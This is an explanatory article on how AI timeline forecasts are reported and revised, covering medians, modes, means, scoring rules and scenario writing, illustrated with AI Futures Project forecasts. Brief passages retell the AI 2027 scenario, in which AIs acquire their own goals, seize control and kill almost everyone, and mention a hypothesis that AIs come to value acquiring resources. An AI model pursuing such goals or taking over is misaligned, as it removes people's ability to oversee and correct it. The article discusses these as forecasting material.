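# Median, Modal and Scenario Forecasts of AI Timelines: How Forecasters Report and Revise Their Central Estimates

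## What a timeline forecast is and who makes them

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a particular level of capability, or milestone, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. Because the date is uncertain, a full forecast is a probability distribution over possible dates and may include some probability that AI never reaches the milestone. AI researchers give these forecasts in surveys, users of forecasting platforms post them online, and a few small research groups build quantitative models to produce them.

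The public usually hears a forecast as a single year, because a distribution is awkward to repeat. That year can be the forecaster's single most likely year or the median, the date by which the forecaster gives even odds of arrival. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story of the near future that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues released in April 2025, has superhuman AI arriving in 2027, but the team's medians were later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story in a livelier style, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that others on the team had theirs later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. In November 2025 the team added a note to the story's front page explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecast's median can fall after its most likely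 year because of the shape that these distributions usually take.

### The forecasters and the scenario

The AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, gets most of its funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Kokotajlo, its executive director, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and in 2021 wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Eli Lifland, a research lead, specialises in forecasting AI capabilities and ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Brendan Halstead, a researcher finishing a mathematics degree at MIT, is a lead author of the group's current model and first published his own dates with it in August 2026. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the April 2025 forecast for coding AI and also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for estimates. FutureSearch's chief executive,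 Dan Schwarz, was once chief technology officer of the forecasting platform Metaculus.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a dated account of one possible course of events. Lifland retold the plot on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, and by early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated its coding. China steals the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. OpenBrain's AIs then take over its research, improve themselves, and by the end of 2027 are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AIs have goals of their own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company continues, and the AIs gain control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to a safer design, which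 works. The authors presented the scenario as "one of many possible futures" and published separate numerical forecasts alongside it.

### Reading the two curves

Forecasters draw a distribution of arrival dates as a cumulative curve or a density curve. The height of the cumulative curve at date t, written F(t), is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then, so the curve never falls. The density curve is the slope of the cumulative curve, and it is high where the forecaster assigns a lot of probability to a short period. The area under the density curve between dates a and b is the chance of arrival between them, which equals F(b) − F(a).

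Halstead's forecast from August 2026 is a good example. Its milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since moved to earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, but the August figures include enough points to trace a curve. Three come from the chart that accompanied the forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and Halstead gave the other two, for 2030 and 2035, in the text.

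| Date | Chance that AC has arrived by then | Average added per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% | – |
| January 2029 | 50% | 20 points |
| January 2030 | 60% | 10 points |
| January 2035 | 80% | 4 points |
| January 2050 | 90% | 0.7 points |

The middle column shows the cumulative curve's values at five dates. The right-hand column is a rough version of the density curve, which starts high and then declines gradually for decades.

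A percentile is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches a given level. Halstead's 10th percentile was January 2027, his 50th (the median) was January 2029 and his 90th was January 2050. Forecasters usually report their uncertainty as the 80% interval, which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Halstead gave a 10% chance of arrival before his interval and a 10% chance of arrival after it or never. Half of the probability inside the interval falls in the first two of its 23 years.

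A distribution is right-skewed when it peaks at early dates and has a long, thin tail of later ones. All three August forecasts had this shape, though to very different degrees. Kokotajlo's median, November 2027, came ten months after his 10th percentile and 29 months before his 90th. Lifland's median, January 2030, came two and a half years after his 10th percentile and almost 41 years before his 90th, which was October 2070. Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed on the 10th percentile and differed by 14 months on the median, but their 90th percentiles were nearly 20 years apart. They disagreed mostly about how long AC might take if it did not come soon, which a comparison of medians alone would not show.

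The way a question is framed also affects the curve. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, half the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half estimated the year in which it would reach certain probabilities. Tom Adamczewski found in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that respondents who were given years made systematically later forecasts, even though both kinds of answer are points on the same cumulative curve. For the automation of retail sales work, the median answer in that half was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the other half gave 2043 or earlier as the year for a 50% chance. Adamczewski advises summarising such a survey with two points on the curve instead of its median year. For the 2023 survey, those are a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance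 by 2103.

### Why the late side is longer

The skew arises partly because a milestone that AI has not yet reached cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive in 2070 or 2150, or not at all. In December 2025 Kokotajlo, whose dates are among the earliest in the field, wrote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he saw a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still not exist in 2050. If a forecaster thinks a milestone may never arrive, the cumulative probability curve levels off below 100%. If the chance that it never arrives is above 10%, the forecast has no 90th percentile.

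Forecasters tend to be unsure by a factor rather than by a fixed number of years, which skews their forecasts toward later dates. If they were unsure by a fixed amount, say two years either way around a date ten years off, the calendar alone would not produce much skew. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) broke the path to coding AI into steps and gave most of them a lognormal distribution, which is symmetric in ratios. For the step of making a capable coding AI fast and cheap enough, Lifland's median was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. The low end is about a seventh of the median and the high end about seven times the median, but in months they are about 6 below it and 41 above it. The total of several such steps also has a long right tail.

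Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that progress would slow if the milestone did not come early. They halved the growth of computing power from 2029, because companies would struggle to keep raising their spending at the same rate, and slowed the growth of the research workforce from about 2028. Simulations that do not reach the milestone before these slowdowns therefore reach it later than they otherwise would.

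### The milestones

When the AXRP interviewer asked Lifland why the scenario has superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first wanted to know what "superhuman" meant, because the answer depends on the milestone. The group's forecasts repeatedly use four milestones, in rough order of difficulty: the Automated Coder, the Superhuman Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

The AI Futures Project defines the Automated Coder more precisely for modelling. The AI alone, using 5% of a company's computing power, must get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI. It need not be good at deciding what to code.

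The Superhuman Coder (SC), the headline milestone of April 2025, is somewhat harder to reach. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include building and running experiments, but not thinking them up. Jurkovic gave a 50% chance of SC by 2028, and Lifland gave the same chance by 2030. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gave FutureSearch's forecast as 2033. SC arrives in March 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario.

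A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also do the research work that a Superhuman Coder (SC) leaves to people, which the group calls research taste: setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The group's November 2026 definition places SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In 2025, a SAR also had to work 30 times as fast as the best researcher and in 30 times the numbers, but the group dropped both requirements that December. SAR dates from early 2025 and late 2026 therefore refer to different things. The change also makes the order of difficulty loose, because a SAR must by definition be an Automated Coder but no longer needs the speed of an SC.

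Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. This is what the group means by AGI when it charts its forecasts. As a concrete test, the AI should be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

The steps between milestones could be short. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, gave a 15% chance that the first Superhuman Coder would also be a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the scenario puts only five months between the two. Even so, a forecaster's median differs from one milestone to the next. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for a Superhuman Coder and 2031 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*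 (2026).

The wording of a question can change the median forecast by decades. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked some questions about when machines would outperform workers at every task, and others about when they would do so in every occupation. Using the same method as earlier analysts, Adamczewski gives a median of 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the 63-year gap seems to reflect the wording more than a considered view of the technology.

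### The conditions

A date also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the rest of the world. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown by governments or companies. They forecast when the leading company would have a Superhuman Coder internally, and they expected its internal systems to be about a month ahead of its public ones, possibly as much as six months.

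In August 2026 the group conceded in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had not been clear about its assumption on slowdowns. Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming that there would be none. The group decided that its dates would from then on be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts have the same condition, worded as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

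Assuming no slowdown can change a forecast a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody slows down, and also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past 2030. The forecaster's published median, which assumes no slowdown, would be 2030. But if the slowdown is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, the overall chance of the milestone arriving by the end of 2030 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

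## Median, mode and mean of an arrival date

Two forecasters who agree on the milestone, the conditions and the whole probability curve can still announce dates years apart if one gives the median and the other the mode. The mean of the same curve would usually be later than either. The three dates differ because most AI forecasts have a long tail of late dates; on a symmetric curve with one peak, they would be the same.

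### Definitions

The median, where the cumulative curve F(t) reaches 50%, answers the question "by when is the milestone as likely as not to have arrived?"

The mode is the date at which the density curve f(t) is highest. Forecasters who think in calendar years instead give the modal year, the year during which F rises the most. This is the single most likely year, but its probability can still be low because the total probability may be spread over dozens of years.

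The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability, or ∫ t f(t) dt. If t is the wait from today, the mean is also the area between the cumulative curve and the 100% line. It is how long the wait would be on average if history could run many times, which matters when a cost builds up with every year of waiting. A programme that spends $10 million a year until the milestone arrives has an expected cost of $10 million times the mean wait in years, whatever the median is.

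The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* gave the median, mode and mean for growth and inflation, as Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt note in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019). The AI Futures Project's comparison of its 2025 and 2026 forecasts gives modal years and medians but no means.

### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster gives the wait for some milestone a lognormal distribution, so that the logarithm of the wait is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let the median wait be five years, so that μ = ln 5 = 1.61, and let σ = 1. Moving one standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.7, so the forecaster sees a 68% chance of a wait between 1.84 and 13.6 years.

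The median wait is exp(μ), or five years, which gives 1 January 2031.

The mode comes from the density:

f(t) = 1/(tσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln t − μ)²/(2σ²))

The exponential factor is highest at five years, but the 1/t factor moves the peak of the density earlier. The 1/t factor is there because a year is a larger proportional increase in the wait early on than later. The wait doubles between year one and year two, but grows by only a tenth between year ten and year eleven. Setting the slope of ln f(t) to zero gives ln t = μ − σ², so the mode is exp(μ − σ²), or 1.84 years, which falls in early November 2027.

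The mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), or 8.24 years, which falls in late March 2034. It exceeds the five-year median because the lognormal is symmetric only in ratios. Waits of 1.84 and 13.6 years differ from five by the same factor, but their average is 7.7. The latest tenth of outcomes accounts for 39% of the mean.

The forecaster gives a 16% chance of arrival before the mode and a 69% chance of arrival before the mean. The 80% interval runs from 1.4 to 18 years, or from May 2027 to January 2044. These figures are as of 1 January 2026 and would shift as time passed without an arrival.

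The gaps depend on σ. Here are three forecasters with the same median and different amounts of uncertainty:

| σ | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of arrival before the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 years (2029) | 5 years (2031) | 5.7 years (2031) | 31% |
| 1 | 1.8 years (2027) | 5 years (2031) | 8.2 years (2034) | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 years (2026) | 5 years (2031) | 15.4 years (2041) | 7% |

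The least certain of the three forecasters has the earliest mode and the latest mean. That forecaster gives a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and an 18% chance of a wait longer than 20 years. The most certain forecaster gives a 3% chance of the early arrival and less than a 1% chance of the long wait. An early mode can therefore reflect wide uncertainty as much as a belief that the milestone is close.

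### Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, the milestone his group treats as AGI, had a shape similar to the worked example's. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord put the mode of Kokotajlo's distribution in 2028, the median in 2030, and the 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 27% chance of arrival by 2028. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's stated median in January 2026 was December 2030, within a month or so of the median in the worked example.

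Ord also divided the forecast by US presidential term. The lognormal example gives much the same figures:

| Period | Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast | Lognormal example (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 31% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 32% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 15% |
| Later | 24% | 21% |

The two curves differ more at the far end, where Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is after 2050 and the example's is in 2044. Widening the lognormal would not reproduce his forecast. Ord describes the forecast's interval as running from about one year to about 25 years away. A lognormal with those percentiles has a median of five years and a σ of 1.26, but its mode comes after about one year, in 2027. Kokotajlo's curve peaked later, in 2028, so a reader could not have worked out his mode from his median and interval alone.

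Ord thinks no single number describes this curve well. The peak is its only visible feature, but Kokotajlo thought arrival by that date was unlikely, and the median doesn't stand out on the graph. The forecast has since moved a long way. In November 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### Cutting up time

The mode depends on how the forecaster divides the calendar. In the lognormal example, with the curve unchanged, the most likely period is different for each size of slot:

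| Size of slot | Most likely slot | Chance of arrival in it |
|---|---|---|
| Month | October 2027 | 1.1% |
| Calendar year | 2027 | 12.6% |
| US presidential term | January 2029 to January 2033 | 32% |
| Decade | The 2030s | 44% |

The density curve peaks in early November 2027, but October is the most likely month because it has 31 days and November has 30. The most likely calendar year is 2027, but it leads 2028 by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a trivial change of view would move the modal year. The current presidential term is less likely than the next one partly because it had only three years left when the forecast began. The 2020s were similarly cut short, with only four years left.

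A logarithmic time axis moves the peak later. On such an axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one year to two is as wide as the step from ten to twenty. The height of the curve becomes t × f(t), which cancels the 1/t in the lognormal density and leaves a bell curve with its peak at five years. Two charts of the same forecast could therefore correctly show its peak in different years, 2027 and 2031.

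The median does not have this problem. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that percentiles carry over to any new scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. If half the probability lies before January 2031, half of it still lies before January 2031 when the axis shows months or logarithms. The same is true when the axis shows the total computing power that the forecaster expects companies to have built by each date, as long as that total always rises. The mean carries over from years to months but not to logarithms. In the example, averaging the logarithms of the waits and converting back gives five years instead of 8.24.

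### "Never" and forecasts with two peaks

Any chance that the milestone never arrives makes the mean infinite. If the cumulative curve levels off at 95%, it stays 5 percentage points below the 100% line forever, so the area between them, which determines the mean, is infinite. A forecaster can get a finite mean by averaging only the cases in which the milestone arrives, but that mean leaves out the chance that it never does.

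The median changes more gradually. Suppose the forecaster in the example decides that there is a 5% chance of never, and scales down the rest of the curve to fit. The median moves from January to May 2031. With a 20% chance of never it moves to November 2032, and with a chance above 50% there is no median. The mode stays in November 2027 throughout, even with a 90% chance of never, so it does not show how much the forecaster doubts that the milestone will ever arrive.

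The median, mode and mean all summarize a forecast with two peaks poorly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that current methods are enough and the milestone arrives between 2027 and 2029, and a 55% chance that it needs a new idea and arrives in the 2040s. Each probability is spread evenly over its period.

The mean is in mid-2037, when this forecaster thinks arrival is impossible. The mode is in 2027 to 2029, where each year has a 15% chance, compared with 5.5% for each year of the 2040s, though the forecaster thinks the later period is more likely overall. The median is November 2040. If news then leads the forecaster to move ten percentage points from the later period to the earlier one, this modest change moves the median to September 2029, more than eleven years earlier. For a forecast like this, giving the probability of each scenario and a date within each is more informative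 than giving a single central date.

### Which number is best for what

The best number to report depends on how errors are penalized. Gneiting formalizes this with a scoring function S(x, y), which is the penalty for reporting x when the outcome is y. The best report is the one with the lowest expected penalty under the forecaster's own probabilities.

If the penalty is the absolute error, |x − y|, the best report is the median. Moving the reported date one day later increases the error by a day if the milestone arrives before the original date and reduces it by a day if it arrives after. The move therefore lowers the expected error as long as later arrival is more likely than earlier arrival, which is true until the reported date reaches the median.

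If the penalty is the squared error, (x − y)², the best report is the mean. The expected penalty equals the variance of the forecast plus the squared distance between the report and the mean, so reporting any other date increases the expected penalty. Squaring gives one error of 30 years the same penalty as 900 errors of one year, which is why the long tail has so much influence on the mean.

If the penalty is 1 for naming the wrong year and 0 for naming the right one, the best report is the modal year, which has the smallest chance of a miss. In the worked example each number wins by its own standard:

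| Report | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Chance of naming the right calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, November 2027 | 6.6 years | 12.6 years | 12.6% |
| Median, January 2031 | 5.6 years | 11.3 years | 7.2% |
| Mean, March 2034 | 6.3 years | 10.8 years | 4.1% |

Many businesses use the absolute percentage error as their penalty, which divides the error by the actual outcome. Gneiting warns that it favours forecasts well below the mean or median. With a lognormal wait, the best report under this penalty is exp(μ − σ²), which is also the mode, November 2027. Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome moves the best report to exp(μ + σ²), or August 2039. A forecaster could therefore have good reason to report dates almost twelve years apart from the same beliefs, depending on the penalty.

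A good forecaster can also look bad when the score doesn't suit the summary they report. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a "statistician", who knew the underlying process and always reported the true mean, with a "pessimist", who answered 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist did slightly better on absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the mean is the wrong summary to report for that score. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported the median scored 0.86.

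### Why a mode is hard to score

A statistic of a forecaster's distribution is "elicitable" if some scoring function gives it, and no other number, the best expected score. A competition organiser can use that function to reward honest answers. The median is elicitable, as are the mean, if it is finite, and the ends of an 80% interval (the 10th and 90th percentiles). To elicit the 90th percentile, for instance, the organiser makes the penalty per year of error nine times as large when the milestone arrives after the reported date as when it arrives before.

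It is harder to design a penalty that rewards forecasters for reporting the mode. Penalizing them for naming the wrong year works because they choose from a limited list of years. On a continuous time axis, the chance of naming the exact instant is zero, so every report gets the same penalty. Gneiting points out that counting a report as correct if it lies within some margin c of the outcome rewards the midpoint of the most likely window of width 2c, which need not be the mode.

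If the wait is lognormal, the best midpoint is √(mode² + c²), where c is the margin on either side. For the forecaster in the example, a margin of six months gives late November 2027, which is close to the mode. A margin of two years gives September 2028, and a margin of five years gives the end of April 2031, which is later than the median.

The margin can also be a ratio. Gneiting cites Henderson, Jones and Stare, who studied predictions of how long patients will live and proposed counting a prediction of two months as accurate if the patient dies between one and four months later. Under that rule, the forecaster in the example should report the median, five years, which has a 51% chance of being within a factor of two of the actual time, compared with 33% for the mode.

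Gneiting did not know whether any score could elicit the exact mode. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that none can if the forecast can be any density curve. His argument used curves with a very tall, thin spike. The top of the spike is the mode, but the spike can hold so little probability that no number of observations is sure to include one near it.

Few people's beliefs look like that, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved the same thing for continuous curves with a single peak. Their argument starts from almost flat curves, such as two that cover 2030 to 2040, one with a slight bump in 2032 and the other with a slight bump in 2038. A score that elicits the mode must give "2032" a lower expected penalty than "2038" under the first curve, and a higher one under the second. As the bumps shrink, both curves approach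 the same flat line, where the two answers must have equal expected penalties. Repeating this over other periods and pairs of dates shows that the penalty could not depend on the answer at all, which contradicts the assumption that the score elicits the mode.

Some numbers that no score elicits directly can still be calculated from numbers that a score does elicit. For example, the variance can be calculated from the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square. Dearborn and Frongillo, in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018), showed that the mode cannot be calculated this way, at least when the intermediate numbers can be checked against outcomes as means and percentiles can.

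These theorems do not apply to a modal calendar year, because years are discrete. But according to Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, the right-or-wrong penalty is essentially the only score that works for it. This penalty treats an error of one year exactly like an error of thirty. In the worked example, it would also take roughly a million comparable forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who says 2027, and is right 12.6% of the time, from one who says 2028, and is right 12.5% of the time. An AI milestone arrives only once, so its arrival is weak evidence about either a mode or a median. But a forecaster who gives medians for many different questions can at least check whether about half of the outcomes come before them.

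### What people give when asked for one number

Many surveys ask for a prediction and leave the respondent to decide what that means. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) could examine what forecasters meant by their predictions because the US Survey of Professional Forecasters also asks for probabilities. For both GDP growth and inflation, each forecaster gives a single number and a histogram, which assigns probabilities to ranges of possible outcomes.

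The histogram limits what the single number could be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of growth below 2%, a 45% chance of growth between 2% and 3%, and a 25% chance of anything higher. The median must lie between 2% and 3%. If the same person predicts growth of 3.4%, that prediction is neither the median nor within the most likely range.

Engelberg and colleagues found that most of the professional forecasters' point predictions were quite close to the centre of the probability distributions they had just written down. Those that were not tended to be more optimistic about the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode. Closeness to the centre is less reassuring for AI dates than for growth rates, because the mean and mode of an AI forecast can be more than six years apart, as in the lognormal example.

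Dimitriadis and colleagues addressed surveys that collect only a single number by comparing predictions with what later happened. If people report means, their errors should average zero, whatever they knew at the time. If they report medians, outcomes should fall above and below the prediction equally often. The mode has no such direct check, for the same reason that no score elicits it, so the researchers built an approximate one from windows around the prediction that narrow as the data grow.

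They applied the tests to nearly 4,000 answers from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people what they expect their annual earnings to be in four months. The answers fitted modes but not means or medians, which suggests that people were reporting the most likely outcome. However, no measure fitted the answers of younger people with below-median incomes, and several fitted those of people with high incomes. Forecasts of US GDP by Federal Reserve staff fitted only the mean, as one would expect from economists whose models mostly produce means.

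Experiments with ordinary respondents have had similar results. In a 2019 study cited by Dimitriadis and colleagues, Kröger and Pierrot asked participants to summarize a distribution in one number and found that they chose the mode most often. In 1964, Peterson and Miller found that people could accurately report a mode or a median with the right incentive, but struggled with means.

None of these studies covered AI, and expected earnings four months ahead are a far more familiar subject. Still, a survey that asks only "when will AGI arrive?" probably collects a mixture of modes, medians and perhaps means, and averaging the replies would not turn them into any one of the three. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which number to report or how their answers will be scored. For an AI milestone, asking "by what date do you think there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived?"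 specifies the median.

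## How a scenario differs from an estimate

A median or a mode is one number read off a probability curve. A scenario is a whole course of events, and it may have no clear place on that curve even when people call it "the most likely future". That phrase can mean at least four things:

| Meaning | How the forecaster gets it | Probability it carries |
|---|---|---|
| A story dated to the modal year | Picks the single most likely year and writes a story in which the milestone arrives then | The date has the modal year's chance, 12.6% in the earlier lognormal example. The whole story has far less. |
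| A stepwise story | Asks at each step what is most likely to happen next | The chances of all its steps multiplied together, usually a tiny number |
| A median-parameter run | Sets every input of a model to its median and runs the model once | None of its own. The chance of arrival by its date can be well above or below 50%. |
| A typical draw | Settles every uncertain question at random, according to the forecaster's probabilities | Almost none for any particular draw, though nearly all of the probability lies on futures of this kind |

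*AI 2027* is partly a story built around the modal year and partly one built step by step. A scenario need not be a forecast. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The group called it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

### Writing one step at a time

Kokotajlo described the stepwise method in his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and so on. He noted that most authors instead start from an ending and arrange the events to reach it. He tried to write a story for which he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. He sometimes kept an event that seemed implausible because he could not think of a better one, and he expected the real world to diverge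 from the story quickly. The scenario carried the label "Daniel's median future" on the Effective Altruism Forum, although the method does not produce a median.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first and later added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

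Lifland explained a weakness of this method on AXRP. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will leave it out every time. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in 24 months is 52%.

The problem grows with the number of things that could happen. If five independent kinds of drastic event, such as a war or a major theft of AI models, each have a 3% chance every month, there are 120 opportunities for an event over 24 months. The expected number of events is 120 × 0.03, or 3.6, and the chance of none is 0.97 to the power of 120, or 2.6%. The stepwise story would still include no such events, even though the forecaster considers that very unlikely.

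### The most probable history is an unusual one

The quiet history in this example is still more probable than any other single history. A history with drastic events at three specified points, and nowhere else, has a probability of 0.03³ × 0.97¹¹⁷, or about one in 1.3 million. But there are 280,840 ways to place three events among 120 opportunities, so the chance of exactly three events is 21%, about eight times that of the quiet history. The chance of between two and five events is 73%.

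Information theorists describe this with the typical set, the sequences that are about as surprising as sequences from that source usually are. They measure the surprise of an outcome with probability p as log₂(1/p) bits. The average surprise per step is the entropy, H, and a sequence of n steps is typical if its probability is close to 2^(−nH). In the example, H is 0.194 bits. The quiet history has only 0.044 bits of surprise per step, because nothing unlikely happens in it, so it is far from typical. As the number of steps grows, the chance that the actual history is in the typical set approaches 100%, while the probability of the single most likely history approaches zero. With the five kinds of event over ten years, a quiet history would have a chance of about one in 86 million, but it would still be the most probable history.

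A writer who picks the most likely event at each step may also miss the most likely scenario overall. Suppose there is a 60% chance of strict AI regulation, followed by one of three equally likely outcomes, and a 40% chance of no regulation, after which one particular outcome is 90% likely. The writer chooses regulation because it is the more likely first step, and ends up with a scenario that has a 20% chance, while the most likely scenario without regulation has a 36% chance.

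### What the authors meant by "mode"

This confusion came up on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review of the scenario's early predictions. One commenter wrote that the authors had always called the scenario faster than their "mode". Lifland replied that it was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028. The commenter then changed "mode" to "median".

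Another reader had heard Kokotajlo use "mode" to mean repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and objected that this would give systematically early dates. Lifland answered that he had meant only the most likely year for a Superhuman Coder to arrive. He thought the mode was not well defined for most other decisions in the story, because it depends on how the writer divides up the options and which earlier events the writer takes as given.

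His example was the goals of a future AI. Suppose a writer gives a 20% chance that the AI is well aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended, and spreads the other 80% evenly over ten specific misaligned goals. "Well aligned" is then the most likely entry, at 20% against 8% for each misaligned goal, even though the writer expects misalignment. The team avoided this problem by first deciding between aligned and misaligned, and only then choosing a specific goal.

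It treated technical breakthroughs in a similar way. Any particular breakthrough is unlikely in any particular month, so a story that takes the most likely outcome each month might never include one. Its authors thought some breakthroughs would probably come before the Superhuman Coder, so they chose the likeliest candidates and placed them just before it. A commenter in the same discussion suggested a general version of this method, in which the writer chooses a feature that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by a certain date, and finds its most likely value. In the example with five kinds of drastic event, the most likely number of events is three. A story with three events is a much better guide to those two years than a story with none, although the writer will almost certainly pick the wrong three.

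Lifland told AXRP that for the main points of *AI 2027*, such as the timeline, misalignment and the government's involvement, he and his co-authors tried to depict what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For the AIs' goals, they listed several hypotheses, which later became a supplement to the scenario, and put the most likely one in the story. In that hypothesis, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

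They also tried not to make events too normal. Lifland now thinks they probably didn't go far enough, though each additional drastic event would have given critics another unlikely thing to attack. The story was not the output of a model, and the numerical forecasts for timelines and takeoff (how fast AI would improve after it automated coding) came later in the project. Those forecasts affected the spacing of the milestones but mostly served to explain the authors' reasoning.

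### Adding up the stages

The stepwise method affects dates even if nothing drastic happens. Suppose an AI milestone requires three successive stages, each independent of the others. Each has a lognormal duration with a median of one year and a σ of 1. The single most likely duration of each stage is 0.37 years, so a writer who gives every stage its most likely duration finishes in 1.1 years. If work starts on 1 January 2026, the possible summaries are:

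| Calculation | Total | Date | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three modes | 1.1 years | February 2027 | 2% |
| Sum of the three medians | 3 years | January 2029 | 33% |
| Median of the total | Roughly 4 years | Around January 2030 | 50% |
| Sum of the three means | 4.95 years | December 2030 | 63% |

The median of the total has no simple exact formula, but the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation estimates it by replacing the total with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. Each stage has a mean of 1.65 years and a variance of 4.67, so the total has a mean of 4.95 and a variance of 14.0. The matching lognormal has σ² = ln(1 + 14.0/4.95²) = 0.45 and a median of 4.95 × exp(−0.45/2), or about 3.9 years.

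The sum of the medians is too early because the stage durations are lognormal. Each stage is as likely to take more than twice its median time as less than half of it, so slow stages add more time than fast ones save. The sum of the modes is earlier still, and it differs from the mode of the total, which is about 2.6 years.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen call this error the summation fallacy in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*. Of the common kinds of estimate, only means can safely be added, and two of their studies showed how the fallacy can bias professionals' time predictions. Adding cautious estimates causes the opposite problem. In the example, the 90th percentiles of the three stages add up to 10.8 years, but there is a 90% chance of finishing all three within a little over nine years.

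The dates diverge less when delays in one stage tend to come with delays in the others. If all three stages were always fast or slow by the same factor, the total would be three times the length of one stage. Adding the stages' medians would then give the total's median, exactly three years, and adding their modes would give its mode, 1.1 years. The lengths of the stages of AI progress are probably partly correlated. A chip shortage, for instance, could slow all of them, while difficulty training AIs to choose good experiments might affect only one.

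### Running a model on median inputs

A forecasting model run with every input at its median can give a different date from the model's median arrival date. The AI Futures Project reports both dates and notes that they sometimes differ significantly. It calls the first the "arrival date with median parameters". To find the second, it runs many simulations with randomly drawn inputs and takes the date by which half of them have reached the milestone.

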